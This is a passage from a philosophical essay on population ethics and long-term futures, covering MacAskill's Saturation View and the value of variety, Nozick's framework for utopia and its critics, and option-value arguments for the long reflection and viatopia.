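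MacAskill defends confinement in two ways. First, he says that the map only has to capture "variety worth having", and that our reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion shows that whatever variety the barely good lives have is not worth much. Livermore gives a reason to doubt this inference. He notes that the philosopher David Heyd describes such a population as "swarming", which suggests creatures that are all alike. Parfit's own example has people living on potatoes and muzak. We may be repelled partly by the sameness. Livermore asks us to picture a large population as varied as the small happy one, in which everybody is an individual but has more setbacks and fewer happy moments. He thinks it is not altogether obvious that preferring this population would be repugnant. If he is right, we can infer little from the intuition about how much variety among barely good lives is worth.

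MacAskill's second defence appeals to similarity itself. Creative insight and the appreciation of the sublime don't seem to come in barely good forms, and he can't think of many experiences that come *only* in such forms. He also argues that barely positive welfare is a tiny part of the possible range, so it should contain little of the variety. But this second argument is hard to reconcile with his rule that welfare is not part of a type, since a narrow range of welfare could contain a great many types.

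One reader of the Forethought post calls confinement an "ad hoc mathematical patch" and thinks that barely good lives could just as well be the more diverse ones. Another reader, commenting on MacAskill's follow-up post, *The Saturation View some responses*, points out that the Repugnant Conclusion returns if every type can occur at low welfare.

The view has more trouble with whole lives than with experiences. A life of rapture and agony may contain every kind of experience and still be barely good on balance. If the view counts experiences, a vast population of these "rollercoaster" lives can be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. MacAskill accepts this and says he doesn't find it repugnant. A commenter on the Forethought post argues that the value of such lives would add up without limit, since experiences can be endlessly complex and distinct. The formal theory rules that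 out only by stipulating that the value available across the whole map is finite.

### Variety within a life and first realisations

To support the idea that near-copies lose value, MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has yet felt. Another moment is very slightly better, so an optimiser produces the better one endlessly and the first never happens. He feels this as a tremendous loss.

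He next argues that most of us, if offered an extremely long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if we were guaranteed never to be bored. C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare suggested that we judge outcomes impartially by imagining that we live all the lives in them. If we want variety in one very long life, we should want it in that combined life too.

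A reader of the follow-up post doubts the first step, arguing that the twentieth viewing of a film is worse than the first because we remember the plot. Without remembering earlier viewings, this reader would choose the better experience every time. That matters for the comparison because no copy of Chidi remembers being another. Another reader objects that we judge a life as a whole but needn't judge a universe that way.

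There is also a gap between the two steps, since each life in the copied future can itself be varied. To reach the value of variety *between* lives, we have to treat the lives as parts of something larger. MacAskill proposes this in his replies to comments on the Forethought draft. He calls it "uniting", and suggests that if the boundaries between persons are not morally deep, perhaps all beings are like one collective person. But the same premise also led, by way of "disuniting", to the total view, so we can't use it to decide which of the two to accept.

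His remaining argument is about firsts. The original of Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than a replica, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. Perhaps there is also special value in a kind of experience being realised at all. The analogy is imperfect, because the original *David* differs from its replicas in having been made by Michelangelo, whereas on the Saturation View the first instance of an experience is worth no more than an identical later one. The view uses only the weaker idea that each further instance adds less value.

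Baum and Owe look for the same intuition where no one's welfare is at stake. They imagine that the universe is about to end and only one capsule will survive. If they could fill it with either three cups or a cup, a ball and a shoe, they would send one of each. They recognise that we might value these objects only as relics of humanity, as we value Napoleon's hat because it was his. So they replace them with three unknown objects that have never existed, and then let a random process fill the capsule. They still hope for one of each, and conclude that diversity has some intrinsic value even among objects that nobody will see.

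Livermore would have to disagree, since nothing in the capsule has experiences. The result may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because if we want variety among unknown objects as much as among lives, we may be responding as collectors would. Baum and Owe suspect that taste affects at least one of their own intuitions, namely that there could be too much diversity. They think more diversity is better on balance, but their ideal collection of a hundred objects would contain only 80 to 90 kinds, in unequal numbers, because one of each makes a monotonous pattern.

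They are much more cautious about how far diversity matters. They imagine a genie that will arrange the whole cosmos in the morally best way, and ask whether it should fill space with endless copies of whatever is most valuable. One of them would use diversity only to break ties, and so would have to choose the copied future over the varied one, because the copied future has higher welfare. The other would give up only a little of other values for diversity. MacAskill's view gives variety far more importance. Even in the nine-cell model, no monoculture can reach more than two thirds of the highest possible value, and he thinks the true limit is a tiny fraction of it.

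### Good for nobody

In a comment on the draft, Elliott Thornley objects that variety benefits no one. He asks what we could tell a person whose life we made worse to make the universe more varied. We could point to the variety, but he argues that nobody in that universe gains from it or cares about it. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes that we should judge a utopia by how good it is to live in, not by how interesting it is to look at.

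MacAskill replies that the claim that variety has value is about the pattern of value in the world, so it doesn't follow from benefits to individuals. A strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature apart from what they do for people. He compares this to a single life. If someone chooses a varied life over endless repetition of their best moment, most of their moments are less good than they could have been, but that is no objection to the choice.

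The first part of this reply will persuade people who already accept such values, but Thornley can reject them all without contradiction. The parallel with a single life is weaker, because I live through both my best and my lesser moments and can be glad of the variety, whereas nobody lives the universe's whole life. On the other hand, there is often no one who is wronged in the way Thornley describes, because the choice of a future also affects who will live in it.

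Another critic, writing in 2026, illustrates the point with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one version, the first person has a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one version, yet on the Saturation View the first version is better. The critic thinks we can make sense of this only by imagining an onlooker who sees both rooms and enjoys the contrast. The critic calls such an imaginary beneficiary a *reified referent*, and proposes testing every claim about value by restating it in terms of what some being feels.

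One reply is that nobody feels total welfare either. The critic answers that a sum at least counts things that exist, whereas a discount for similarity depends on a relation that no one experiences. But choosing to add people's welfare, rather than average it or give priority to the worst off, is also a judgement about the whole. The critic also raises the case of equality. If the people in the rooms have welfare levels of 2 and 10, neither of them feels the inequality, yet many of us would still prefer 6 and 6. Anyone who rejects variety because no one feels it should be ready to reject that preference too. The sealed rooms are therefore a good argument against variety for those who count only felt welfare, but a less effective one against egalitarians.

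### The tycoon

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries that the view favours inequality. Suppose a billion people have equal, moderately good lives, and some extra resources become available. Their kind of life is already common, while no one yet lives as a tycoon, so on this view it might be best to give all the extra resources to one person.

This effect can be strong in the nine-cell model. If one edge type already has 54 units of welfare, one more unit of that type adds about 0.01 to the value of the future, while one unit of the type on the opposite edge adds about 0.43, more than forty times as much.

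MacAskill replies that merely making someone better off doesn't change their type. On his view, if variety is held fixed, inequality never makes a future better, and it makes it worse if we give extra weight to the badly off. An unequal future can be better only because it is more diverse, just as someone who values art may prefer an unequal society with great art to an equal one without any. This answers the charge that the view treats inequality as good in itself. But great wealth changes what a person's life is like, so the tycoon may well add a new type, and MacAskill accepts that the unequal distribution would sometimes be better.

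The same difficulty arises when we can save lives. Livermore imagines a scarce medicine that could save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or an equal number of people from a large, homogeneous one. Valuing diversity gives us a reason to save the small group. He suggests that equal respect for persons might override that reason here, and that diversity might count for more in deciding who gets a scarce fertility treatment, where the choice affects which people will exist. A major reason MacAskill counts experiences rather than whole lives is to avoid favouring "weirdos" over "normies". This reduces the bias, since an unusual person has many ordinary experiences, but it doesn't remove it, because people in a rare culture presumably have some rare experiences too.

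The most extreme cases occur near the ceiling. One newsletter commenter says the view implies that one person eating a single M&M, if nobody had ever tasted anything like it, could be better than any number of people enjoying a familiar kind of bliss. MacAskill concedes the general point that no benefit of a fixed size makes much difference once the relevant part of the map is nearly full, but argues that this happens only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. Critics can reply that the Repugnant Conclusion also involves astronomical numbers, yet he counts it against the total view.

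### Is the map discovered or fitted?

All of these results depend on the map. In the nine-cell model, copies of an edge type can be worth almost 6, while copies of a corner type can't reach 4, because of where the types are. The results also depend on how large a difference must be to count. A newsletter commenter imagines a life rich in friendship, scholarship, sport and art, and asks how bad it would be to copy it. On a coarse map, that one life already covers most of the important territory. On a very fine map, a life devoted to a single style of painting adds something new, and so does every small variation on it, until we seem to be "collecting permutations".

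MacAskill says he chose much of the structure because it produces the ranking he wants, and he leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could support it. Cosmos Institute objects to fitting the structure to the ranking. But we can judge some similarities independently. For example, we can tell that a horse's experience is closer to a cat's than to an octopus's without knowing which future that will favour. We have no such independent way to judge how much value each region of the map can hold, how far one experience's contribution extends to similar experiences, or how little space barely good lives take up.

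Ethicists ordinarily fit theories to considered judgements, and supporters of the total view also appeal to intuitions. But if MacAskill chose low-welfare confinement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding it is not further evidence that the map is right. The choice also affects comparisons about which we have no firm intuitions. He suggests that a future full of joyful and highly diverse human-like lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would leave out every kind of mind unlike ours. How close that future comes to the best depends on how much of the map we assign to lives that nobody has yet experienced.

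## Letting the inhabitants choose

To use MacAskill's map, someone has to decide how much value each kind of experience can hold, including kinds that nobody has had yet. Other philosophers think no one should decide this. In their view, the inhabitants of a good future make it for themselves. Its worlds may turn out very different because people differ and are free to act on their differences, but these philosophers would also see nothing wrong with everyone freely settling into the same way of life.

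People have defended this view by arguing that a planner's knowledge is limited, that it is important for people to live their own lives, and that some values conflict in ways no common scale can resolve. These arguments are independent and support freedom under different conditions.

### What a planner cannot know

Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar, argued in the 1790s that people need both freedom and a variety of situations to develop their abilities. Cosmos Institute quotes his remark that "uniformity of position" hinders even the freest and most self-reliant person. John Stuart Mill took the epigraph of *On Liberty* (1859) from Humboldt and defended what he called "experiments of living". Mill thought that different lives suit different people, and that we find out which by trying them. He suggested that fitting a man with a life is no easier than fitting him with a coat, which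 has to be made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse.

Neighbours learn from these experiments too. Suppose forty people start a farm where they raise all their children in common, and most of them leave after six years. Without living there, everyone else has learned something about communal childrearing that they could not have worked out in advance. So even people who are happy with convention have a reason to put up with eccentrics.

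The economist Friedrich Hayek applied a similar idea to whole societies. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that an economy depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Millions of people each have a small part of this knowledge, and prices let them respond to what others know without anyone collecting it all. Cosmos Institute extends the argument from goods to values, and holds that the common law, science and language work the same way. It says a planner could not assemble the knowledge even in principle, because much of it exists only in what people do and nobody can write it down.

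In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge affects it and we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. He was arguing against people who claimed to foresee where history was going, especially Marxists. Cosmos Institute uses the argument against theories that rank futures, which is a stretch, because ranking two futures means judging which would be better, not predicting which will happen.

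A more plausible version is that theorists have little basis for assigning values to experiences that no mind has had. Someone listing the finest human experiences in 1600 couldn't have predicted hearing a symphony orchestra, and would have had little basis for judging how good it would be even if someone had described it to them.

All these arguments depend on our ignorance. Hayek accepted this in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where he wrote that there would be little case for liberty if there were omniscient people. If an adviser knew us well enough to pick better lives for us than we pick for ourselves, the argument from knowledge would support obeying the adviser. Learning may not require everyone to be free, either. A planner could set up a thousand worlds, assign people to them at random, and perhaps learn more than by waiting for volunteers. One can reply that conscripts would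 teach us little about living somewhere by choice, but that reply works only if choosing affects how a life goes.

### A life of one's own

Mill wrote that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is theirs, even if it isn't the best in itself. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, developed this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, an autonomous person is partly the author of their own life. This requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

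Raz uses two invented characters to explain what makes options adequate. A man falls into a pit and lives there for the rest of his life, with enough food to survive. He can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing he decides matters much. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions matter enormously, but she can think only about staying alive. Both make choices all day, but neither has the options needed to be the author of their life.

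Authorship might be valuable in two ways. A life may go better for the person who lives it if they are its author, in which case authorship is part of welfare and an optimiser can include it in the score. Or authorship may give a life a standing that means other people may not replace it, even with a better one. Parents may be right that their adult daughter would be happier as a doctor than as a potter, and still have no right to enrol her in medical school. Giving authorship a higher score doesn't capture this second idea, because a high enough score for something else could always outweigh it.

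Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile, so a cruel life is no better because someone chose it freely. This makes his position more demanding than the slogan that people should live as they like, and he has to rely on judgements about which lives are worthwhile.

Using authorship to object to the copied future is harder than it looks. Each copy of Chidi wonders whether to become a composer and decides to do so, just as the original did. If authorship depends only on what happens within a life, the copies have as much of it as he had. Raz's independence condition offers a way to deny this. A designer gave the copies their characters and circumstances knowing exactly what they would decide, which resembles manipulation even though it happened before they existed. But parents and teachers also shape our characters with hopes about what we will choose,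 and most of us don't conclude that our lives belong to them. The objection therefore depends on whether designing a person for one particular life is relevantly different from raising or teaching one.

### When ultimate values conflict

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, gave another reason to care about choice in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958). He argued that we can't realise all ultimate values together, and that we have no common scale for deciding how much of one to give up for another. A world of silence and prayer can't also be a noisy trading city, and each has goods that the other lacks. Berlin thought that people value the freedom to choose so highly because they face choices like this, and that it would lose its importance if all good things fitted together.

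Unlike the argument from knowledge, this argument would hold even if an adviser knew everything about both worlds, because the adviser would still have no measure by which one is better than the other.

However, as the political theorist George Crowder objected in 1994, Berlin's claim doesn't entail that people should be free. If ultimate values have no common scale, then liberty is only one value among others, and pluralism gives no grounds for saying that a ruler who puts piety or public order above it is mistaken. A ruler could accept Berlin's claim and still close the trading city because they like silence.

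Pluralism does take away one excuse for doing so, since the ruler can no longer say that the silent world is better. To argue from pluralism to liberty, we need a further premise, for example that when reasons alone can't settle a choice, the people who will live with it should make it. That premise is about authority, and a person could accept it without accepting anything Berlin says about values.

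### Nozick's imagined worlds

The American philosopher Robert Nozick turned this outlook into a model in "A Framework for Utopia", the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He does so partly because people differ so much. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Picasso, and asks what society would be best for them all, including whether it would be rural or urban and whether it would have marriage or religion. He finds it incredible that one answer could suit everybody. He doesn't need to deny that some lives are objectively better than others, because the best life might still differ from person to person.

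Utopia should be the best world for each person in it, and the model helps work out what that would involve. You imagine a world you would like to live in, with any inhabitants you like. Each of them can stay or leave for a world they imagine, and the people in that world have the same choice. Nozick calls a world that everyone is free to leave an *association*, and one that some people cannot leave an "east-berlin". An association is *stable* if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather belong to and that they believe would last. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) notes that it is controversial to base the analysis on the members' own judgement, with no outside standard by which they could be wrong.

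Nozick then asks what stable associations would be like. You couldn't be an absolute monarch who lives off everyone else, since your subjects would imagine the same world without you and move there. For the same reason, no group of members could do better by leaving together. Communities would also compete for members. If a doctor would add 20 units of value to either of two communities and one offers her 12, the other can offer 13, and the bidding continues until she receives about 20. The exception is a community whose members all accept some other principle for dividing value, such as equal shares, because anyone who disagrees will already have left.

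Nozick expects a stable association to contain people with many different talents. People who all want to be the best at the same thing get in each other's way, whereas a musician and a mathematician can each enjoy the talent the other has developed. This variety arises because people want each other's company, without anyone having to give it a weight.

In Nozick's model, you could imagine people who want nothing more than to be your slaves. They would never leave, so your world would be stable. To close this loophole, Nozick forbids you to imagine people in a way that you know will make them want to live in your world above all others. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, describes a version of the loophole that could really happen, in which states use AI to create members whose values match the state's, so that no one ever wants to leave. Nozick can exclude such people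 by stipulation, but a real society would need a law about what kinds of minds people may create, and someone to enforce it.

Nozick also admits that he has not shown that stable associations exist. If a community's total income were the square of the number of its members, and they shared it equally, ten members would get 10 units each and twenty would get 20 each. Everybody would keep leaving for larger communities, and no finite community would last.

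### From the model to actual communities

Nozick applies the model to our world by replacing imagined worlds with communities that people can found, join if the members admit them, and leave. He lists several ways our world differs from the model. We can't create the neighbours we would like, so there may not be enough people who want the kind of community we want. Communities can attack or pollute one another. Finding out about other places takes time, moving costs money, and some communities will try to keep their members from learning about the alternatives. People therefore end up in whichever available community comes closest to what they care about.

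The communities can be as strict as their members like. A kibbutz may insist on equal sharing and let no one opt out without leaving. Nozick thinks a state may not do this to its citizens. He identifies the framework with a *minimal state*, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else.

Nozick has a further argument for people who believe that one kind of society is best for everyone. They still have to find out which it is. With a *design device*, people think about the best society, decide on one and build it. Nozick asks us to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether the reasons we smile at them also apply to us. A *filter device* starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. In the framework, people try out communities and leave or change those they dislike, while others copy the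 successful ones. As communities improve, people become less willing to accept what used to be the best on offer, and they think of better new ones. They can also retry a rejected idea when conditions change because they remember it, which biological evolution can't easily do.

A filter has the advantage of taking less knowledge to build than the final product. We may know that we don't want communities that people are desperate to leave without knowing what the ideal community looks like. But this filter selects for communities that people want to stay in. If there is an objectively best society, as Nozick's opponents in this argument believe, the filter will select it only if people tend to recognise better lives when they see them.

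In an aside on genetic engineering, Nozick applies the same idea to what kinds of people there will be. He complains that biologists assume someone must specify the best types of person. He suggests a "genetic supermarket" in which prospective parents choose, within certain moral limits, so that no central decision fixes the human type. Parents would still be choosing for their children. Inhabitants can decide how to live but not what characters they start with, so in a future with many new kinds of minds, somebody else will always make part of the choice.

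### Contentment without choice

In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader points out that Nozick's arguments don't establish diversity as the goal, though readers tend to think they do. If everyone had the same preferences, a single uniform community would be best, and a diverse set of communities would leave some people worse off by their own standards.

Bader also shows that outside the model we can't infer much from people staying where they are. They may dislike where they live but be unable to afford to move. They may be waiting for others to go first, have false beliefs about the alternatives, or lack the willpower to leave. A state that subsidised moving could bring more people into communities they prefer than a minimal state would. The state might also have to pay for experiments, since people in Nozick's framework are free to stagnate.

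Bader's most damaging point is that communities can meet Nozick's condition for utopia even if nobody chose where to live. Suppose an authority works out which community each person would prefer, sends them there by force, and then bars the exits. If everybody is glad to be where they are, every community meets the condition. They would also meet it if the authority brainwashed or killed the discontented. Choice "drops out of the picture", in Bader's words, because the condition depends only on whether the people who exist now prefer their own community to the others.

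That authority has produced the planner's version of the varied future, with different worlds whose inhabitants are content but cannot leave. Nozick's utopian model therefore gives no reason to prefer the open future to the planner's. Nozick defends rights against force and murder earlier in the book, but he wanted this chapter to stand without them. Anyone who objects to confining people who are not trying to leave needs an argument from authorship or rights.

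Treating the framework as a means to an end causes a related problem. In one of Bader's examples, a community can survive only if a certain member stays, but that member would rather be elsewhere. If the member leaves, everybody else loses the community they consider ideal. If the aim is to have as many people as possible in the community they prefer, we should make the member stay. A defender of the framework who finds this unacceptable is honouring freedom of movement rather than promoting it.

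### Archipelagos and personal universes

Later writers have changed the model in ways that show these problems more clearly. In "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals a large group of unclaimed islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to found a colony. Conservatives, communists and libertarians each sail off and live by their own rules. Alexander keeps a central government above the islands, which stops them from attacking or harming one another, makes sure that children learn about other ways of life, and protects everyone's right to leave. Because the islands are empty, no group has to take land from anyone or persuade a majority. A civilisation spreading to uninhabited planets might be in a comparable situation for a while.

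The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Free to Optimize" (2009) deals with a threat that the right to leave does not prevent. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence manages the details of everyone's life well. It coerces nobody, but people no longer steer their own lives in any serious sense, because a much more capable agent is steering for them. Yudkowsky would rather have the superintelligence improve the background rules people live under and let them work out the rest. He compares this to courts that follow precedent. Judges who ignored precedent might sometimes reach a better result in a single case, but people could not plan around their decisions.

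This is a version of the argument from authorship. Its drawback is that if the superintelligence holds back, some people will make mistakes it could have prevented. Those who design the rules have to decide which mistakes are too serious to allow, and an optimiser will say that they can only do this by comparing the value of running one's own life with the harm that results.

In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) goes furthest in removing the need to agree. He describes what engineers would have to do to build AI systems that act on human values: find out what each person values, combine the results in a way everyone accepts, and build a system that acts on the combination. Yampolskiy thinks combining conflicting values is the hardest part and may be impossible, so he proposes to skip it and give each person a simulated universe that adjusts to their preferences.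 People could live as kings or as slaves, face any level of danger they enjoy, and undo what they regret. Two people could share a universe if they agreed on a common set of values, though it would suit each of them less well, and he wants them to have a "divorce" option.

Personal universes come closer to Nozick's model than any actual community could, because they don't interfere with each other and the company you want is always available. But people in Nozick's worlds could leave, so no one could be an exploiting monarch. In a personal universe you can be one, because your subjects may be characters without any experiences. If they do have experiences, they are trapped. And if you want real companions, you have to find people who also want to live with you, and you must again agree with them on what the world should be like.

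Yampolskiy also suggests that users should probably forget they are in a simulation, so that they don't suffer from feeling that nothing around them is real. This may make them happier, but it reduces their capacity for choice, because they can't decide to go somewhere they don't know exists.

Some decisions would still have to be shared. Yampolskiy assigns a superintelligence to run the physical world, protect the computers and divide resources between the universes, and he counts this among the proposal's unsolved problems. He claims that his scheme is better for everyone except those who want others to be less well served, which seems too strong. A perfect simulation would not satisfy someone who wants the Earth's real forests to survive, or who hopes to persuade everyone else to share their faith.

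Despite these difficulties, the general idea has become popular. Ramsahoye calls Nozick's framework arguably the closest thing to a consensus about a good future among several communities that discuss advanced AI, and traces its influence on MacAskill's proposal of a *viatopia*, a society in which many moral views can flourish. Ramsahoye also worries, as an optimiser would, that if different cultures persist for ever and nothing selects between them, there may be plenty of pluralism but no moral progress.

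### The planner's mistake and the optimiser's answer

Cosmos Institute grants that the Saturation View leads to better verdicts than the total view, but argues that MacAskill changed the formula and kept the underlying mistake of treating a future's value as a quantity that a theorist can calculate from outside. If a designer filled every region of MacAskill's map with happy lives, the resulting variety would not have come from people finding out for themselves what is worth wanting.

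The charge is unfair if it means that MacAskill wants somebody to plan everyone's life, since a person can rank futures without saying who should bring about the best one. It is more serious as a claim about knowledge, because the people whose experience would test MacAskill's ranking have not lived yet.

An optimiser can reply that the critics also rank futures. Cosmos Institute says that some futures are much better than others, and it presumably reached this view the way MacAskill reaches his, by considering what those futures would be like. A commenter on the essay asks whether its objection is to all top-down theorising, and doubts that not thinking would be better.

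The critics can reply that an obvious comparison takes much less knowledge than a complete ranking. We don't need an integral over all possible experiences to see that a free and prosperous future is better than one in which everybody is a slave. This is correct, but it covers only the easy cases. It is harder to decide whether to use a galaxy's resources for the best known life or for a thousand slightly worse ones, and a civilisation that declines to rank these options will still end up with one of them.

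The optimiser can also point out that somebody has to choose the framework and enforce it. Nozick wants a central authority to stop communities from invading each other, settle their disputes and protect the right to leave. He asks whether this rules out some choices in advance, and concludes that the framework "should be fixed as voluntary". This suits people who want to live out their ideal with like-minded others or who hope to convert everyone by persuasion, but not those he calls imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into a single pattern. The philosopher Mark Fowler (1980), in *Stability and Utopia*, objected that imperialistic communities see the minimal state as "forcing its ideals on them".

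Bader accepts that every framework does this to people who would prefer a different one. He defends the minimal state by arguing that it is compatible with satisfying everyone's preferences about their own community. No framework could also satisfy everyone's preferences about other people's communities, because those conflict. But a person who cares more about saving their neighbours' souls than about where they live has no reason to accept that only preferences about other people's communities should go unsatisfied. Nozick's later position is more openly moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he came to hold that a society should coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", made up of rights against interference. The founders of a framework would be enforcing that ethics on people who reject it.

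Defenders of choice must admit that the founders still decide some things for other people, but they can say that the founders decide much less. To set up the framework, the founders need to know how to keep the peace and make it possible to leave, but not which lives are best. An optimiser who is uncertain about the good may well support the same framework for that reason. The two sides would disagree if the inhabitants, free and well informed, settled on a future that the optimiser had strong grounds to think much worse than another they could have had. The optimiser would then want to change the framework, while someone who believes that people are entitled to make their own future would leave it in place.

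## Keeping options open and dividing the future

Mill and Hayek defended free experiment because nobody yet knows which ways of life are best. An optimiser can agree with them completely. A civilisation that wants the highest-scoring future but doubts its own way of scoring has a reason to avoid steps it can't undo and to let different worlds try different things, even if it sees no value in variety or choice for their own sake. How strong this reason is depends on what people will learn and what they will do with the knowledge.

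### What an open option is worth

Economists have studied this problem for wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered development that is irreversible and has uncertain effects. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates their model in its simplest form, with one decision now and another later.

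Suppose a government can dam a valley now, dam it later, or leave it wild. Once it builds the dam, it can't restore the valley. Building now brings 5 units of benefit in the present, and waiting brings none. In the future period, the dam will be worth 20. The wild valley will be worth 36 if its plants contain useful medicines and 0 if they don't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and everyone will know which is true before the later decision. These numbers are invented.

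A planner who works only with averages will build at once. The wild valley is worth 18 on average, which is less than 20, and building early adds 5, for a total of 25. But a government that waits can decide after it hears about the plants. Half the time it will keep a valley worth 36, and half the time it will build a dam worth 20, so waiting is worth 28 on average. It should wait. Let W be the later worth of the wild valley and D that of the dam, and let E stand for the average over the possibilities. The *option value* of leaving the valley wild is

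E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]) = 28 − 20 = 8.

This quantity is never negative, because a government that learns more can still do whatever it would have done without learning. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. But waiting can still be a mistake. If building early brought 10 units instead of 5, the government should build now, because it would get 30 units in total rather than 28. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning if one preserves from the net value of preserving. In the original example, where building early brings 5 units, the first is 8 and the second is 3.

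According to the OECD, this reasoning requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The need for learning distinguishes option value from the value that Raz and Mill saw in having a choice. The power to dam the valley has no option value if no possible discovery would lead anyone to use it. But a person may care about being free to leave home even if nothing could persuade them to go.

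### The long reflection and viatopia

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to civilisation as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), which the forum post *What is existential security* quotes, he recommends that humanity first reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe and keep it low, then spend a long time working out which future would be best, and only afterwards try to bring it about. Ord calls the middle stage the *long reflection*. The reference entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from a few centuries to a million years.

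In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is valuable before anyone settles the stars. If civilisation could last for billions of years, he says, this is like spending a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. He wants people to leave as much as possible undecided at the start, including which method of moral philosophy to use. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a highly capable AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AI systems supply arguments and leave the judgements to people, at least at first.

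Leaving the valley wild keeps both options open, but a civilisation may have no equally neutral way to wait. Someone would have to stop every group that wanted to settle the stars early, for thousands of years, and an authority with that much power might be hard to remove. Stocker raises a similar problem in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. MacAskill suggests that the participants might enhance their own intelligence first, but whether to alter human nature is one of the main questions they are supposed to discuss. Altering it beforehand might rule out the best future.

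MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, set out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A *viatopia* is a society that has not yet reached one of the best possible futures but is well placed to get there, even if nobody knows what such a future would be like. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when several huge problems arise at once. A viatopia would have things that help with almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep a wide range of futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values.

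He adds that a viatopia should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. Its founders therefore have to fix some institutions to leave other things open, much as Nozick's founders fix the right to leave.

The main danger for such a society is lock-in. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists possible examples, including a permanent world government, the first division of resources in space, and early decisions about the rights of digital beings. It recommends delaying such decisions, for instance by requiring countries to renew treaties, and improving those that can't wait. In one hypothetical case, terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century unless countries form a strong world government. The government would remove the risk but permanently reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent, through lost diversity and greater control over citizens.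 If an unharmed future is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95, so the choice that makes extinction less likely is worse.

These figures assume that we know how much harm an institution will do over the whole future, which is the sort of thing we are least able to predict. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes this objection to treaties about space. A treaty we write now may prevent more capable people from writing a better one later. Requiring renewal would help, but only if later people honour the requirement.

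MacAskill has argued that society's values are malleable now and may harden later, so people alive today can shape them for a very long time. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this contentious and objects that MacAskill and his movement have appointed themselves humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. This objection is weaker against delaying a decision than against making it, but the people who design a waiting period still decide who takes part in it and what nobody may do until it ends.

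### Will later people use the option?

Suppose one of two futures is worth 100 and the other is worth 0, and nobody yet knows which is which. If a civilisation commits now, it has an even chance of getting 100, so its choice is worth 50. Waiting costs 10. Later people will study the question, and they will identify the better future with probability 0.9. With probability q, they will act on their conclusion. Otherwise they will choose for some unrelated reason, and do no better than by tossing a coin. The expected value of waiting is

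90q + 50(1 − q) − 10 = 40 + 40q.

Waiting is better than committing at once only if q, the probability that later people follow their conclusions, exceeds 0.25. Waiting is worth 80 if they always do so, but 44 if they do so one time in ten, in which case the civilisation would have done better to commit at once.

The low threshold of a quarter depends on the generous assumption that selfish rulers would choose as if by coin toss. They might instead reliably prefer the worthless future because it suits them, in which case waiting is better only if q exceeds two thirds. If they would bring about a third future, worth −100, that an early commitment would have ruled out, q has to exceed about 0.84.

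A forum post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, makes a related objection to an argument about human extinction. Some people say we should keep civilisation going even if we doubt that its future will be good, because our descendants can always end it but nobody can bring it back. The post replies that this option matters most in the worst futures, where the inhabitants would be least likely to have the power or the will to use it. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who observe that people unselfish enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably settle it fairly decently if they went ahead.

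The average value of q can therefore be misleading. Suppose later people are equally likely to be conscientious, with q equal to 1, or selfish, with q equal to 0. If the two futures differ in value by 100 whoever decides, learning adds 20 on average, which is more than the 10 lost by waiting. But suppose the futures differ by only 20 when conscientious people decide, because they would run either one well, and by 180 when selfish people decide. The average difference is still 100 and the average q is still a half, but learning adds only 4 on average, so waiting is a mistake.

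Good motivation may not be enough either. A commenter on the post imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and pause for a long reflection on whether to make them green or blue. People might likewise reflect carefully and still endorse cruel punishments. Whether q is high enough therefore depends partly on whose values we use to score the result.

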